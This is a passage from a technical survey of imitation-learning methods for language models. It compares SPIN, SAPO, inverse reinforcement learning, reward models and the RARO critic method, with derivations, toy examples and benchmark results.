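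After two more iterations, GSIL reached 42.15 on HumanEval, while its GSM8K score fell to 30.51. On a separate dialogue task, GPT-4 preferred the replies of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with GSIL to the dataset's preferred answers about 60% of the time. GSIL also outperformed DPO on UltraFeedback, although it was trained without the rejected answers. Its demonstrations still depended on preference judgements, because GPT-4's ratings determined which answers counted as preferred.

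### SAPO: rewriting part of the expert's answer

SPIN generates rejected answers for the whole dataset before it trains on any of them, so by the end of an iteration they come from an outdated version of the model. *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (SAPO; Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead alternates between generating and training in small batches. It also changes what the model generates.

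SAPO picks a random point in the expert's answer, has a model rewrite the next stretch of text (up to 256 tokens in the experiments), and then attaches the expert's original ending. For one of the seven emails, the rejected version might keep the author's greeting and sign-off but have a new middle. With DPO's loss, the greeting cancels out because it has the same probability in both versions, so training concentrates on the point where they diverge. The ending does not cancel, because its probability depends on the text before it.

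Such a hybrid is not a sample from any version of the model. SPIN's update rule relies on rejected answers sampled from the old policy, so it does not apply to SAPO.

SAPO rewrites the text with a model whose parameters are a running average of the policy's recent ones, so it changes more smoothly than the policy. It stores the resulting pairs in a replay buffer and draws its training batches from there. The buffer is a queue that holds 2,000 pairs and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. The loss can be DPO's or ORPO's. ORPO adds a preference term to the cloning loss and uses no reference model.

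Yin and colleagues used a dataset of 7,600 dialogues. Ordinary DPO and ORPO trained on both the preferred and rejected answers, while SPIN and SAPO used only the preferred ones. The table gives average scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard. SPIN's score is from after three iterations.

| Model and loss | Labelled pairs | SPIN | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 63.26 | 64.38 | 65.21 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 63.63 | 64.57 | 64.68 |
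| Llama-3-8B, ORPO | 66.57 | 65.24 | 67.36 |
| Mistral-7B, ORPO | 64.23 | 59.51 | 65.07 |

SAPO had the highest average in all four comparisons, though its lead over SPIN was only 0.11 points on Mistral with DPO's loss. But SPIN did better with both versions of Llama on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares single replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo. As with UltraChat, language models had written the "expert" answers, and GPT-4 Turbo had assessed them.

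Yin and colleagues also removed parts of SAPO one at a time, using Llama with ORPO's loss. Rewriting the whole answer instead of a segment lowered the leaderboard average only from 67.36 to 67.18 and raised the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 50.39 to 52.00. Rewriting segments therefore did little for quality, though segments are quicker to generate than full answers.

Taking rejected answers directly from the current policy made a bigger difference. IFEval fell to 36.73 and the leaderboard average to 65.97, while MT-Bench rose slightly from 7.45 to 7.49. Yin and colleagues attribute the declines to the volatility of a policy that changes at every step. Keeping the reference model fixed also lowered the average, which with DPO's loss on Llama was 64.45, compared with 65.21 when the running average regularly replaced the reference model.

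## How the preference loss follows from adversarial imitation

Chen and colleagues arrived at SPIN's loss by designing a game between two versions of a model. Zeng and colleagues start instead from inverse reinforcement learning and simplify the search for the expert's reward until no separate reward is left. Their argument has five steps:

1. Find the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely, on the assumption that the expert follows the best policy for that reward. This means maximising $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)]$, where $\pi_r$ is the policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
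2. Rewrite the search as a game between a reward and a policy: $\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
3. Let the players take turns. While the policy stays at $\pi_t$, draw $y$ from the expert and $y'$ from $\pi_t$, and train the reward to maximise the average of $\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)$. The game itself calls for the average of the plain difference, $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$.
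4. Use the formula for the best policy to replace the difference in rewards with $\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}$.
5. Stop requiring $\pi_r$ to be the best policy for some reward. Train a language model $\pi_\theta$ in its place, with the previous policy $\pi_t$ as the reference.

The result is SPIN's loss.

### What assuming a reward adds

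The assumption in step 1 is weaker than it looks, because if the reward can be any function, the search ends at the policy that cloning would choose, as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues expect inverse reinforcement learning to generalise better than cloning because it models what the expert is trying to achieve. Any such advantage has to come from limits on the reward, such as those imposed by the network that represents it, or from how training finds the reward.

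The game is equivalent to the original search if the policy can be any distribution. The highest possible value of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the policy's best response gives the normalising constant that the likelihood needs. In the example of the three replies about Thursday's meeting, the expert gives them with probabilities $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$, the reference with probabilities $(0.2,0.3,0.5)$, and $\beta=1$. With the best reward, the game has a value of 0.498, which is also how much the average log-likelihood of the expert's answers rises when the policy moves from the reference distribution to the expert's.

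If the language model can't represent every distribution, the game's value is too high by $\beta$ times the smallest reverse KL from any policy the model can represent to $\pi_r$. The reward player can then gain by choosing a reward whose best policy the model can't represent, even if that reward explains the demonstrations no better.

### Why the logistic loss needs a moving reference

The logistic loss in step 3 stops the reward from growing without limit, as in Chen and colleagues' derivation. If the policy stays at $(0.2,0.3,0.5)$ and the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1, the expert's average reward is 0.8 higher than the policy's. Doubling the rewards doubles this gap, so maximising the gap alone would increase the rewards indefinitely.

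This happens only because the policy is fixed. In the full game, the policy responds to each new reward, and doubling these rewards lowers the game's value from 0.473 to 0.387.

The logistic loss prevents the runaway growth but changes the learned reward. When $z$ is near zero, $\log\sigma(z)$ is close to $-\log2+z/2$, so training from a flat reward starts in the same direction as with the plain difference. If training continues to the optimum, the reward becomes $\log(\pi_E/\pi_t)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

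A new problem appears when the policy matches the expert. With the plain difference, the two averages in the gradient cancel and the reward stays as it was, but with the logistic loss, the best reward becomes the same for every answer, because nothing distinguishes the expert's answers from the policy's. A constant reward does not counteract the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back to the reference. With $\beta=1$ and exact steps, the toy policy jumps from the reference $(0.2,0.3,0.5)$ to the expert's $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$, then back, and keeps alternating. With a larger $\beta$, it settles between the two.

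Using the previous policy as the reference solves this, because a flat reward then leaves the policy unchanged. Zeng and colleagues write that their formula reduces exactly to SPIN's once they drop the optimality constraint and train the policy directly. But their formula still has a fixed reference at that point, so moving the reference is a further change, which the logistic loss requires. The drawback is that the KL penalty then limits how far the model moves in each iteration, but not how far the final model can end up from the original.

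### When the model can't represent the best policy

Replacing the reward difference with log-ratios is exact if $\pi_r$ is the best of all possible policies. SPIN restricts the reward to log-ratios of language models, which ensures that a language model can represent that policy.

Suppose the model can't tell B from C, so it always writes them equally often, and it starts at $(0.2,0.4,0.4)$. With $\beta=1$, minimising SPIN's loss gives $(0.6,0.2,0.2)$, as does cloning. A separate reward model could learn that the expert prefers B to C. The best policy for that reward would be the expert's, and the closest the model could get to it in reverse KL is about $(0.63,0.18,0.18)$. Training on this reward can't make the model avoid C while keeping B, but it does make the model write both a little less often, an effect that is lost when the policy is substituted for the reward.

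Dropping the optimality constraint in step 5 seems to matter less, since any language model is the best policy for its own implicit reward. But it does matter if the reward is limited to simple functions, because the constraint then excludes most policies. It also matters when data are scarce, because most possible answers appear in no pair, and SPIN's loss, like DPO's, doesn't determine how the model should divide probability among them.

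### Judging one answer or two

GAIL's discriminator takes one answer and estimates the probability that the expert wrote it. Zeng and colleagues give a version of the loss for this discriminator for use with language models. SPIN's loss implies a different discriminator, which takes two answers to the same prompt and predicts which one the expert wrote.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the expert and the model give to an answer. GAIL's ideal discriminator has log-odds of $\log(p/q)$. The ideal pairwise discriminator depends only on the difference between two such log-ratios, so its score for an answer can differ from $\log(p/q)$ by any amount that depends only on the prompt. This amount cancels when the scores of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted, as it does in DPO.

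The two discriminators also measure different distances. An ideal GAIL discriminator measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between expert and model, which is 0.125 on the toy prompt. The pairwise discriminator has to tell the ordering (expert's answer, model's answer) from its reverse, so an ideal one measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of these two orderings. On the toy prompt, random guessing has a loss of 0.693 and the ideal pairwise discriminator has a loss of 0.471, so the divergence is $0.693-0.471=0.222$. The pairwise task is easier because each pair contains exactly one expert answer.

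### Which divergence SPIN minimises

Li and colleagues describe SPIN and several older methods as versions of one game with two settings: a *link function* $\sigma(t)$, which transforms the gap $t$ between the expert's average reward and the policy's, and a regulariser, which limits the reward. They assume that the available rewards and policies include the true reward and the best policy.

| Method | Link function | Limit on the reward | Divergence |
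|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SPIN | $t$ | Between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ | Total variation |
| SPIN | $-\log(1+e^{-t})$ | Between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ | KL |
| GAIL | $t$ | GAIL's regulariser | Jensen-Shannon |
| IQ-Learn | $t$ | Squared penalty on expert behaviour | Chi-squared |
| LS-IQ | $t$ | Squared penalty on expert and policy behaviour | Chi-squared from a mixture of the two |

The last three rows restate earlier results, but both SPIN rows depend on conditions that SPIN doesn't always meet.

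For linear SPIN, the total variation result depends on the limit on the reward, as it does for other adversarial methods. But SPIN doesn't limit its implicit reward, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that $R_{\max}$ can be arbitrarily large. If the rejected answers come from a frozen opponent, the linear loss has no minimum, because the model can keep lowering it by pushing the probability of C towards zero, even though the expert writes C 10% of the time.

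*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that linear SPIN has exactly the same expected gradient as cloning if the rejected answers are instead drawn from the current model at every step. Their contribution to the gradient then averages to zero at every step, as it does on the first step of ordinary SPIN, so this form of linear SPIN minimises forward KL. The divergence therefore depends on the loss, where the rejected answers come from, and whether the reward has a limit.

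The same result narrows down why SPIN outperformed further cloning in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Subtracting the model's own answers can't explain the gain by itself, so the gain must come from the logistic loss, the use of an older copy's answers, or the effects of finite samples and imperfect optimisation.

The logistic version's connection to KL doesn't follow from the general game, which applies the link function to the gap between average rewards. The logistic link always increases with that gap, so on a single prompt the same reward is optimal as in the linear case, and the result is again total variation. SPIN has a different objective because it applies the logistic function to each pair before averaging.

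Li and colleagues reach KL by another route. They take SPIN's exact update rule, $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t(\pi_E/\pi_t)^{1/\beta}$, and prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\Vert\,\pi_{t+1})\le\Big(1-\frac1\beta\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\Vert\,\pi_t)\qquad\text{for }\beta\ge1.$$

Substituting the update rule into the KL on the left gives the right-hand side plus the logarithm of the update's normalising constant. When $\beta\ge1$, that constant is at most one, so its logarithm is at most zero and the inequality holds. On the toy prompt with $\beta=2$, the divergence falls from 0.498 to 0.110 in one iteration, well below the guaranteed upper bound of 0.249.

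Li and colleagues call this quantity reverse KL, but its first argument is the expert distribution, so it is the forward KL that cloning minimises. The result therefore gives no reason to expect SPIN to be more mode seeking than cloning. It also doesn't apply to most of Chen and colleagues' training, which used $\beta=0.1$.

### How fast the game converges

Li and colleagues also prove a convergence result for the general game. They measure progress by the *duality gap*, which compares the best result the reward player could get against the average policy with the best result the policy could get against the average reward. At an equilibrium the gap is zero. After $K$ iterations, it is at most of order

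$$\frac{(D+B)\,R_{\max}^2}{\sqrt K},$$

where $D$ is the largest KL divergence from the expert to any available policy, and $B$ measures how far apart the available rewards can be. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many iterations, whereas halving the range of the reward cuts it to a quarter.

The theorem covers a more cautious procedure than SPIN and requires a linear link, a bounded reward and a penalty on how much the reward changes between iterations. The KL penalty $\beta$ also has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt K$, so the policy takes smaller steps in a longer run. The proof ignores the error from estimating each average with a finite sample. The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, while developers use only the last one, as Li and colleagues point out.

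Most of these experiments use only three or four iterations, so the bound gives little information about how close a model is to equilibrium. It is more useful as a reason to limit the size of the reward, which SPIN does not do.

### Demonstrations as rankings

Expert-over-model pairs are one case of a more general game introduced in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022). One player learns a reward that agrees with a set of rankings between behaviours, and the other learns a policy that earns a high reward. The game becomes GAIL or one of its relatives if the only ranking places the expert above the current policy and the reward player maximises the gap between them. It becomes an older kind of preference learning if the rankings compare recorded attempts of varying quality and the reward player uses a Bradley-Terry loss.

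SPIN combines elements of both, since it ranks the expert above the policy but uses a Bradley-Terry-style loss. In the ranking game, Sikchi and colleagues rank behaviours by their average reward. With toy rewards of $\log3$, $0$ and $-\log5$, the expert averages 0.498 and the model −0.585, which satisfies the ranking even though the expert sometimes writes the formal letter. SPIN instead labels individual answers, so when the expert writes C and the model writes A, it marks C as better.

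Sikchi and colleagues propose a loss that trains the reward towards a chosen value $k$ on the higher-ranked behaviour and towards zero on the lower-ranked one:

$$L_k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{lower}}\big[r^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{higher}}\big[(r-k)^2\big].$$

If the only ranking is expert over policy, the best reward for an answer is $kp/(p+q)$, which is $k$ times the output of GAIL's ideal discriminator and so can't exceed $k$. The same loss also works with rankings between two imperfect attempts. These rankings show which of two bad answers is worse, which even unlimited expert data can't show.

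They also bound how far the resulting policy can fall short of the expert. If the policy is optimal for the learned reward, and the reward's error is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible loss, the shortfall is at most $8\varepsilon^{1/4}$ of the largest shortfall possible. The fourth root makes this a weak guarantee, because the bound is smaller than the largest possible shortfall only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.02%.

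In simulated control tasks where the learner saw the expert's states but not its actions, the ranking game learned from fewer interactions than earlier methods. With additional rankings, it also learned from a few recordings to turn a pen in a robot hand, which none of the earlier methods the paper tested could do. These results support adding rankings between imperfect attempts, which SPIN doesn't use.

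### From preference learning back to imitation

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue in the opposite direction. They start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on human comparisons and then optimises a policy against it, and conclude that this procedure imitates the answers people preferred.

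Their starting point is a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}$, which they fit to the preferred answers by maximum likelihood. The loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ is

$$-r(x,y_w)+\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}.$$

The sum runs over every possible answer, and Xiao and colleagues replace its reference model with a distribution that puts half its probability on $y_w$ and half on the rejected answer $y_l$. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model. The reinforcement learning step then minimises reverse KL to the fitted policy.

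The replacement is crude. With the toy rewards, the true sum is 1, but the two-answer version gives 1.6 for A and C and 0.6 for B and C. Whether these errors matter depends on how the pairs were generated. In SPIN, the preferred answer is drawn from the expert and the rejected one independently from the reference. The reward that minimises the pairwise loss is then $\log(\pi_E/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant, the same as for the exact likelihood, so the connection holds exactly.

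The connection to adversarial imitation fails in ordinary RLHF, where both answers come from the reference and a judge picks one. Suppose the reference is $(0.2,0.3,0.5)$ and the judge chooses according to the toy rewards. The preferred answers are then A, B and C with probabilities of about $(0.32,0.37,0.31)$, because many comparisons don't include A and C often wins only because the other answer is also C. RLHF with $\beta=1$ produces $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$, because it fits the judge's rewards rather than the frequencies of the preferred answers. Xiao and colleagues' claim that RLHF ends at the distribution of preferred answers therefore holds for demonstration pairs but not for human-judged pairs in general.

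### When learning a reward can't help

Swamy and colleagues ask what a separate reward model can add if it learns only from data that could have trained the policy directly. A reward model usually has almost the same architecture as the policy, but outputs a single score instead of next-token probabilities. The paper calls such a model *global* because it scores a whole answer at once. A *local* reward model is a language model that scores an answer by summing its tokens' log-probabilities, which gives $\log\pi(y\mid x)$.

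Suppose the global models can express exactly the same rewards as the local ones. The reward that best fits a set of comparisons is then $\log\hat\pi$ for some policy $\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning then maximises this reward plus an entropy bonus. The optimal policy is proportional to the exponential of the reward, $e^{\log\hat\pi}=\hat\pi$, which already sums to one, so it is the same $\hat\pi$ that direct training would have found.

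This holds even with few comparisons that cover the possible answers poorly, provided that both methods optimise exactly. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO with a reference model, under the added condition that the model can represent the best policies. The argument also applies to demonstrations. If the rewards in step 1 are the scaled log-ratios of the available language models to the reference, the best policies for those rewards are the language models themselves, and the search becomes behavioural cloning.

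By the data-processing inequality, a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. Sampling new answers and scoring them with the reward model adds no new human judgements.

### Why it often helps anyway

In practice, reinforcement learning with a reward model tends to beat training the language model directly on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues reproduced the difference while keeping other factors as equal as possible. They trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. Both methods used DPO's loss, the same starting model and the same hyperparameters.

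The offline method trained directly on human comparisons. The online method first trained a global reward model on those comparisons, then generated 25 summaries for each post and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the preferred and rejected answers. With the same number of training steps, the online method clearly did better, and its advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points with smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training with no new human data also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO.

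Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **Easier optimisation.** Extra samples might make a good policy easier to find, even if they add no information. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate.
- **More varied data.** Reward models might make better use of answers from many sources. When all the comparisons came from a single model, online training still improved the offline policy.
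- **Staying close to the reference.** Online methods might control this better. Both methods used the same regulariser here, so it can't explain the whole difference.
- **Better generalisation.** Global reward models did predict unseen human choices more accurately than local ones, and local ones more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. The same order appeared when each model picked the best of many new summaries. But this leaves open why models with the same data and starting point should differ.

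Their preferred explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. Judging a path through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to produce the right direction at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model can learn the rule for judging answers from data that would be too sparse to determine the policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

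This explanation doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that training finds the best fit among all possible rewards. Here training favours simple rewards, so the equivalence no longer holds. DPO can't benefit from simple rewards in the same way, even though its loss contains an implicit reward. A language model's next-token scores act as a soft Q-function, so the score for an opening word must account for every way the answer could continue, and learning those scores is as hard as learning the policy.

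Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summary almost as well as models of the same size, and that larger ones did no better. This suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. They then tried two tasks in which judging should be about as hard as writing, and the advantage almost disappeared in both:

| Task | Why judging is no simpler than writing | Effect of online training after offline DPO |
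|---|---|---|
| Two-word summaries | There is almost no sequence to plan | About 1 percentage point at best |
| Summaries scored by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human summary | The judge has to know the human summary for each post | No improvement |

On the ROUGE-L task, a second pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly, so the models had not already reached the maximum. The two-word result is less clear, because summaries that short may not be able to differ much in quality. Neither experiment measured how complex the reward or the policy was. Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it.

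Xiao and colleagues instead attribute RLHF's advantage over supervised fine-tuning to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL, in contrast to the mode-covering behaviour of forward KL. This may contribute when the two methods use different losses, but it doesn't explain the difference in the summarisation experiments, where the online and offline methods both used DPO's loss.

The experiments used human preferences, but Swamy and colleagues' account implies that SPIN misses the main benefit of learning a reward, because it generates new answers without training a reward model that could be simpler than the policy. Their account also predicts a larger benefit on tasks that need longer planning, such as conversations over many turns or work with tools, but the paper did not test such tasks.

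## What a separately trained reward model adds

A developer with a set of demonstrations can clone them, train on them with an implicit reward as SPIN does, or train a separate reward model to score answers and then use it to improve the policy by reinforcement learning. In theory, the separate model adds nothing if implicit and explicit rewards can express the same preferences and training is exact. The argument for using one therefore depends on experiments, few of which change only the reward.

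### An explicit and an implicit version of one method

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, look for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most likely, and propose two algorithms for finding it. RFT (reward-learning fine-tuning) trains a separate reward model to score the expert's answers above the policy's, then trains the policy on that reward. IRFT, the implicit version, trains the policy without a reward model, directly on the difference between the log-ratios of the expert's answer and one sampled from the policy. IRFT can refresh the sampled answers several times per iteration, and SPIN is the special case that generates them only once.

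A separately trained reward model might keep the policy from ruling out answers that were not demonstrated. Suppose a reference model gives three answers equal probability, and the only demonstration is the third. Cloning moves all the probability to that answer. If the reward has to lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy gives the third answer a probability of $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, which is 79% when $R/\beta=2$. The other two answers keep some probability because the reward is limited, and SPIN's implicit reward has no such limit.

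Li and colleagues tested RFT with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a reward model of 1 billion. They first trained the policy to clone the preferred answers from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained it further, with either cloning or RFT, on the 10,000 answers that an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model scored highest. RFT's answers scored higher than those from cloning, but the same 7-billion-parameter model had both chosen the demonstrations and judged the results.

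The rejected answers in Anthropic-HH provided another test, because none of the methods had trained on them. In unseen comparisons, the cloned model gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. The RFT and IRFT models both gave the preferred answer the higher probability, so a model can learn to favour preferred answers without a separate reward model.

The main test of IRFT used 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations and a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on UltraChat. The model began with an average score of 59.48 on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

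| New answers per two passes over the data | After two passes | After four passes |
|---|---|---|
| Once (SPIN) | 60.32 | 61.02 |
| Five times | 60.71 | 61.03 |
| Eight times | 59.85 | 60.25 |

Using more recently generated answers made little difference, and the best version of IRFT beat SPIN's second iteration by 0.01 points. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, every variant's final score was within half a point of its starting score.

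The study's results favour learning some kind of reward over further cloning. They don't show whether that reward should be a separate model, because the study didn't run RFT and IRFT on the same benchmark.

### Cloning, SPIN and inverse reinforcement learning on UltraChat

Zeng and colleagues compared the approaches more directly. They took a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on UltraChat and trained it further on the same data with either SPIN or inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Like RFT, the IRL method trains a separate reward model and then trains the policy on its scores. Both began as copies of the fine-tuned model. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, which asks 80 questions, each with a follow-up.

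| | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, 1 iteration | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, 2 iterations | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| IRL, 1 iteration | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| IRL, 2 iterations | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

After one iteration, the two methods scored almost the same on the first questions, and IRL's lead came from the follow-ups. A difference of 0.17 on 80 conversations is small, and no margin of error is given. The large gap appeared in the second iteration, when SPIN scored well below the model it had started from.

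That fall is not typical of SPIN. In the original SPIN experiments, the MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.65 over two iterations, which is about where IRL finished here. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* also found that a second iteration of SPIN raised the leaderboard average. Five of the nine people who wrote the 2026 comparison worked on that earlier study and helped to develop the IRL approach, so they may have been better at tuning IRL than SPIN. The collapse shows that SPIN can fail where IRL succeeds, but one run can't show how often.

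Both methods used the same starting model and the same source of demonstrations. But IRL also used a second 7-billion-parameter model and a reinforcement learning step with new answers from the policy, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the reward model from the benefit of those new answers.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the rewards on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The IRL reward model outperformed both SPIN's implicit reward and the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities.

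### Combining demonstrations with human preferences

A separate reward model can learn from demonstrations and comparisons at the same time. In the usual sequence, a developer clones the demonstrations first and then trains a reward model on comparisons alone. Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which Zeng and colleagues describe, instead looks for one reward that explains both:

$$\max_r\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

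As before, $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the reward $r$. In the objective, $\gamma$ weights the demonstrations and $\alpha$ weights the comparisons. With $\gamma=0$, only the comparisons shape the reward, as in ordinary RLHF. Replacing the reward with the policy's log-ratios turns the objective into a cloning loss plus a DPO loss. This method is known as regularised preference optimisation.

The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each of three rewards ranked correctly. All three learned from the comparisons in UltraFeedback, and AIHF also used demonstrations from UltraChat. The average includes a fourth category, ordinary chat.

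| Reward | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 55.92 | 64.14 | 47.33 | 51.21 |
| Ordinary reward model | 56.58 | 63.69 | 69.22 | 71.15 |
| AIHF reward model | 55.37 | 63.98 | 76.75 | 72.63 |

The first two rows compare an implicit and an explicit reward on the same preference data, and the explicit one scores 20 points higher. But the averages imply that DPO's implicit reward ranked only about 37% of the ordinary chat pairs correctly, when guessing would give 50%. This suggests a systematic bias in that model, so the gap may be smaller in other comparisons.

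AIHF's further gain of 1.5 points came almost entirely from reasoning. This result shows that demonstrations can improve a reward model that already has comparisons, but it doesn't test the effect of repeatedly updating the reward and policy, because the rejected answers paired with the demonstrations came from the base model rather than from an improving policy.

### Inverse reinforcement learning without a second model

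*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier et al., 2024) adapts IQ-Learn, which needs no separate reward model, to language models. The paper describes the result as behavioural cloning with an added penalty on temporal differences, which are the differences between the values of successive unfinished answers. The offline version trains only on the demonstrations, without sampling from the model.

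The study compared cloning with several forms of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), including adversarial and online ones. The IRL methods performed as well as or better than cloning on the tasks and produced more varied answers, and the offline version alone brought important improvements. At least some of IRL's benefit over cloning therefore requires neither a second network nor new answers from the policy.

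### Why hidden reasoning changes the comparison

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Demonstrations usually contain only the finished answer. A published poem, for example, comes without the poet's drafts. If $z$ is the reasoning, the probability of the expert's answer is a sum over every chain of thought that could lead to it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

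Suppose a model has two approaches to a puzzle. It takes the first 70% of the time and then gives the expert's answer with probability 0.1, and it takes the second 30% of the time and then gives that answer with probability 0.9. Its overall probability of giving the expert's answer is $0.07+0.27=0.34$. The best way to raise this probability is to take the second approach more often, but the demonstration contains neither approach. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, there are far too many possible approaches to compute the sum.

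Cloning needs this sum, and so does SPIN, because its implicit reward contains the same probability. A separate reward model avoids the sum by scoring only the finished answer. The policy writes some reasoning and an answer, and a high score makes it more likely to write the whole text again. The argument that likelihood is enough assumes that a learner can compute the likelihood, so it doesn't rule out this advantage.

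The likelihood can also be used without a reward model. The policy samples some reasoning, and its reward is the log-probability it then gives to the expert's answer. In the example, this reward averages $0.7\log0.1+0.3\log0.9=-1.64$, while the true log-likelihood is $\log0.34=-1.08$. The average never exceeds the true log-likelihood, so increasing it raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood. But the reward provides little training signal if none of the reasoning the policy samples makes the expert's answer likely.

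### RARO: a critic that compares two answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, introduced a method called RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) to train reasoning from answers alone. One language model acts as both policy and critic. In each round:

1. The policy reasons about each question and answers it several times.
2. The critic receives the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers, without being told which is which. It reasons about them, then picks the expert's answer or declares a tie.
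3. A reinforcement learning step rewards the critic for correct choices and the policy for answers that the critic mistakes for the expert's.

Cai and colleagues first derived a critic that scores one answer at a time, and showed that its training follows the gradient of the likelihood objective. But once the policy comes close to the expert, this critic can't tell their answers apart better than chance, so the policy's reward is mostly noise. Giving the critic the expert's answer alongside the policy's lets it compare the two.

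Allowing ties reduces the noise further. In the mathematical tasks, the critic receives 1 for a correct choice, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake, so a tie has the higher expected reward when its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. The policy receives 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. When the two answers are nearly indistinguishable, the policy therefore gets 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie about 70% of the time.

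RARO also keeps a replay buffer of all past answer pairs. Half of the critic's training pairs come from the buffer and half from the current policy. Without old pairs, the critic can lose the ability to recognise an earlier trick, and the policy can then get reward by using it again. Two smaller changes also help keep training stable. RARO leaves overlong outputs out of the loss, and it removes two normalisation steps that bias the reinforcement learning algorithm's updates.

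Cai and colleagues removed the main parts one at a time and tested each version on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic decides without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

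Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the benefit of sharing one model is uncertain. The replay buffer and the critic's reasoning matter more, because removing either one left RARO no better than cloning, which scored 35.7%. A critic that didn't reason declared a tie every time, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. Without the buffer, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic again ended up declaring only ties. Moderate changes to the tie rewards mattered less, leaving RARO's validation accuracy between 40.2% and 42.0%.

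### RARO compared with cloning and iterative DPO

The main experiments used three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations. DeepMath has about 103,000 problems with final answers. The poetry task uses about 40,000 published poems, for which GPT-5 wrote prompts.

Cai and colleagues compared RARO with five other ways of training:

- **Cloning** trains on the expert's answers.
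- **Rationalisation** has the starting model write reasoning for each expert answer, then clones the reasoning and the answer together.
- **Iterative DPO** starts from the cloned model and runs three rounds of DPO, each time preferring the expert's answer to a new one from the model. This is close to SPIN.
- **RL-Logit** rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more likely, as described above.
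- **RLVR** (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) uses a program that checks whether the answer is right, so it has information that the other methods lack.

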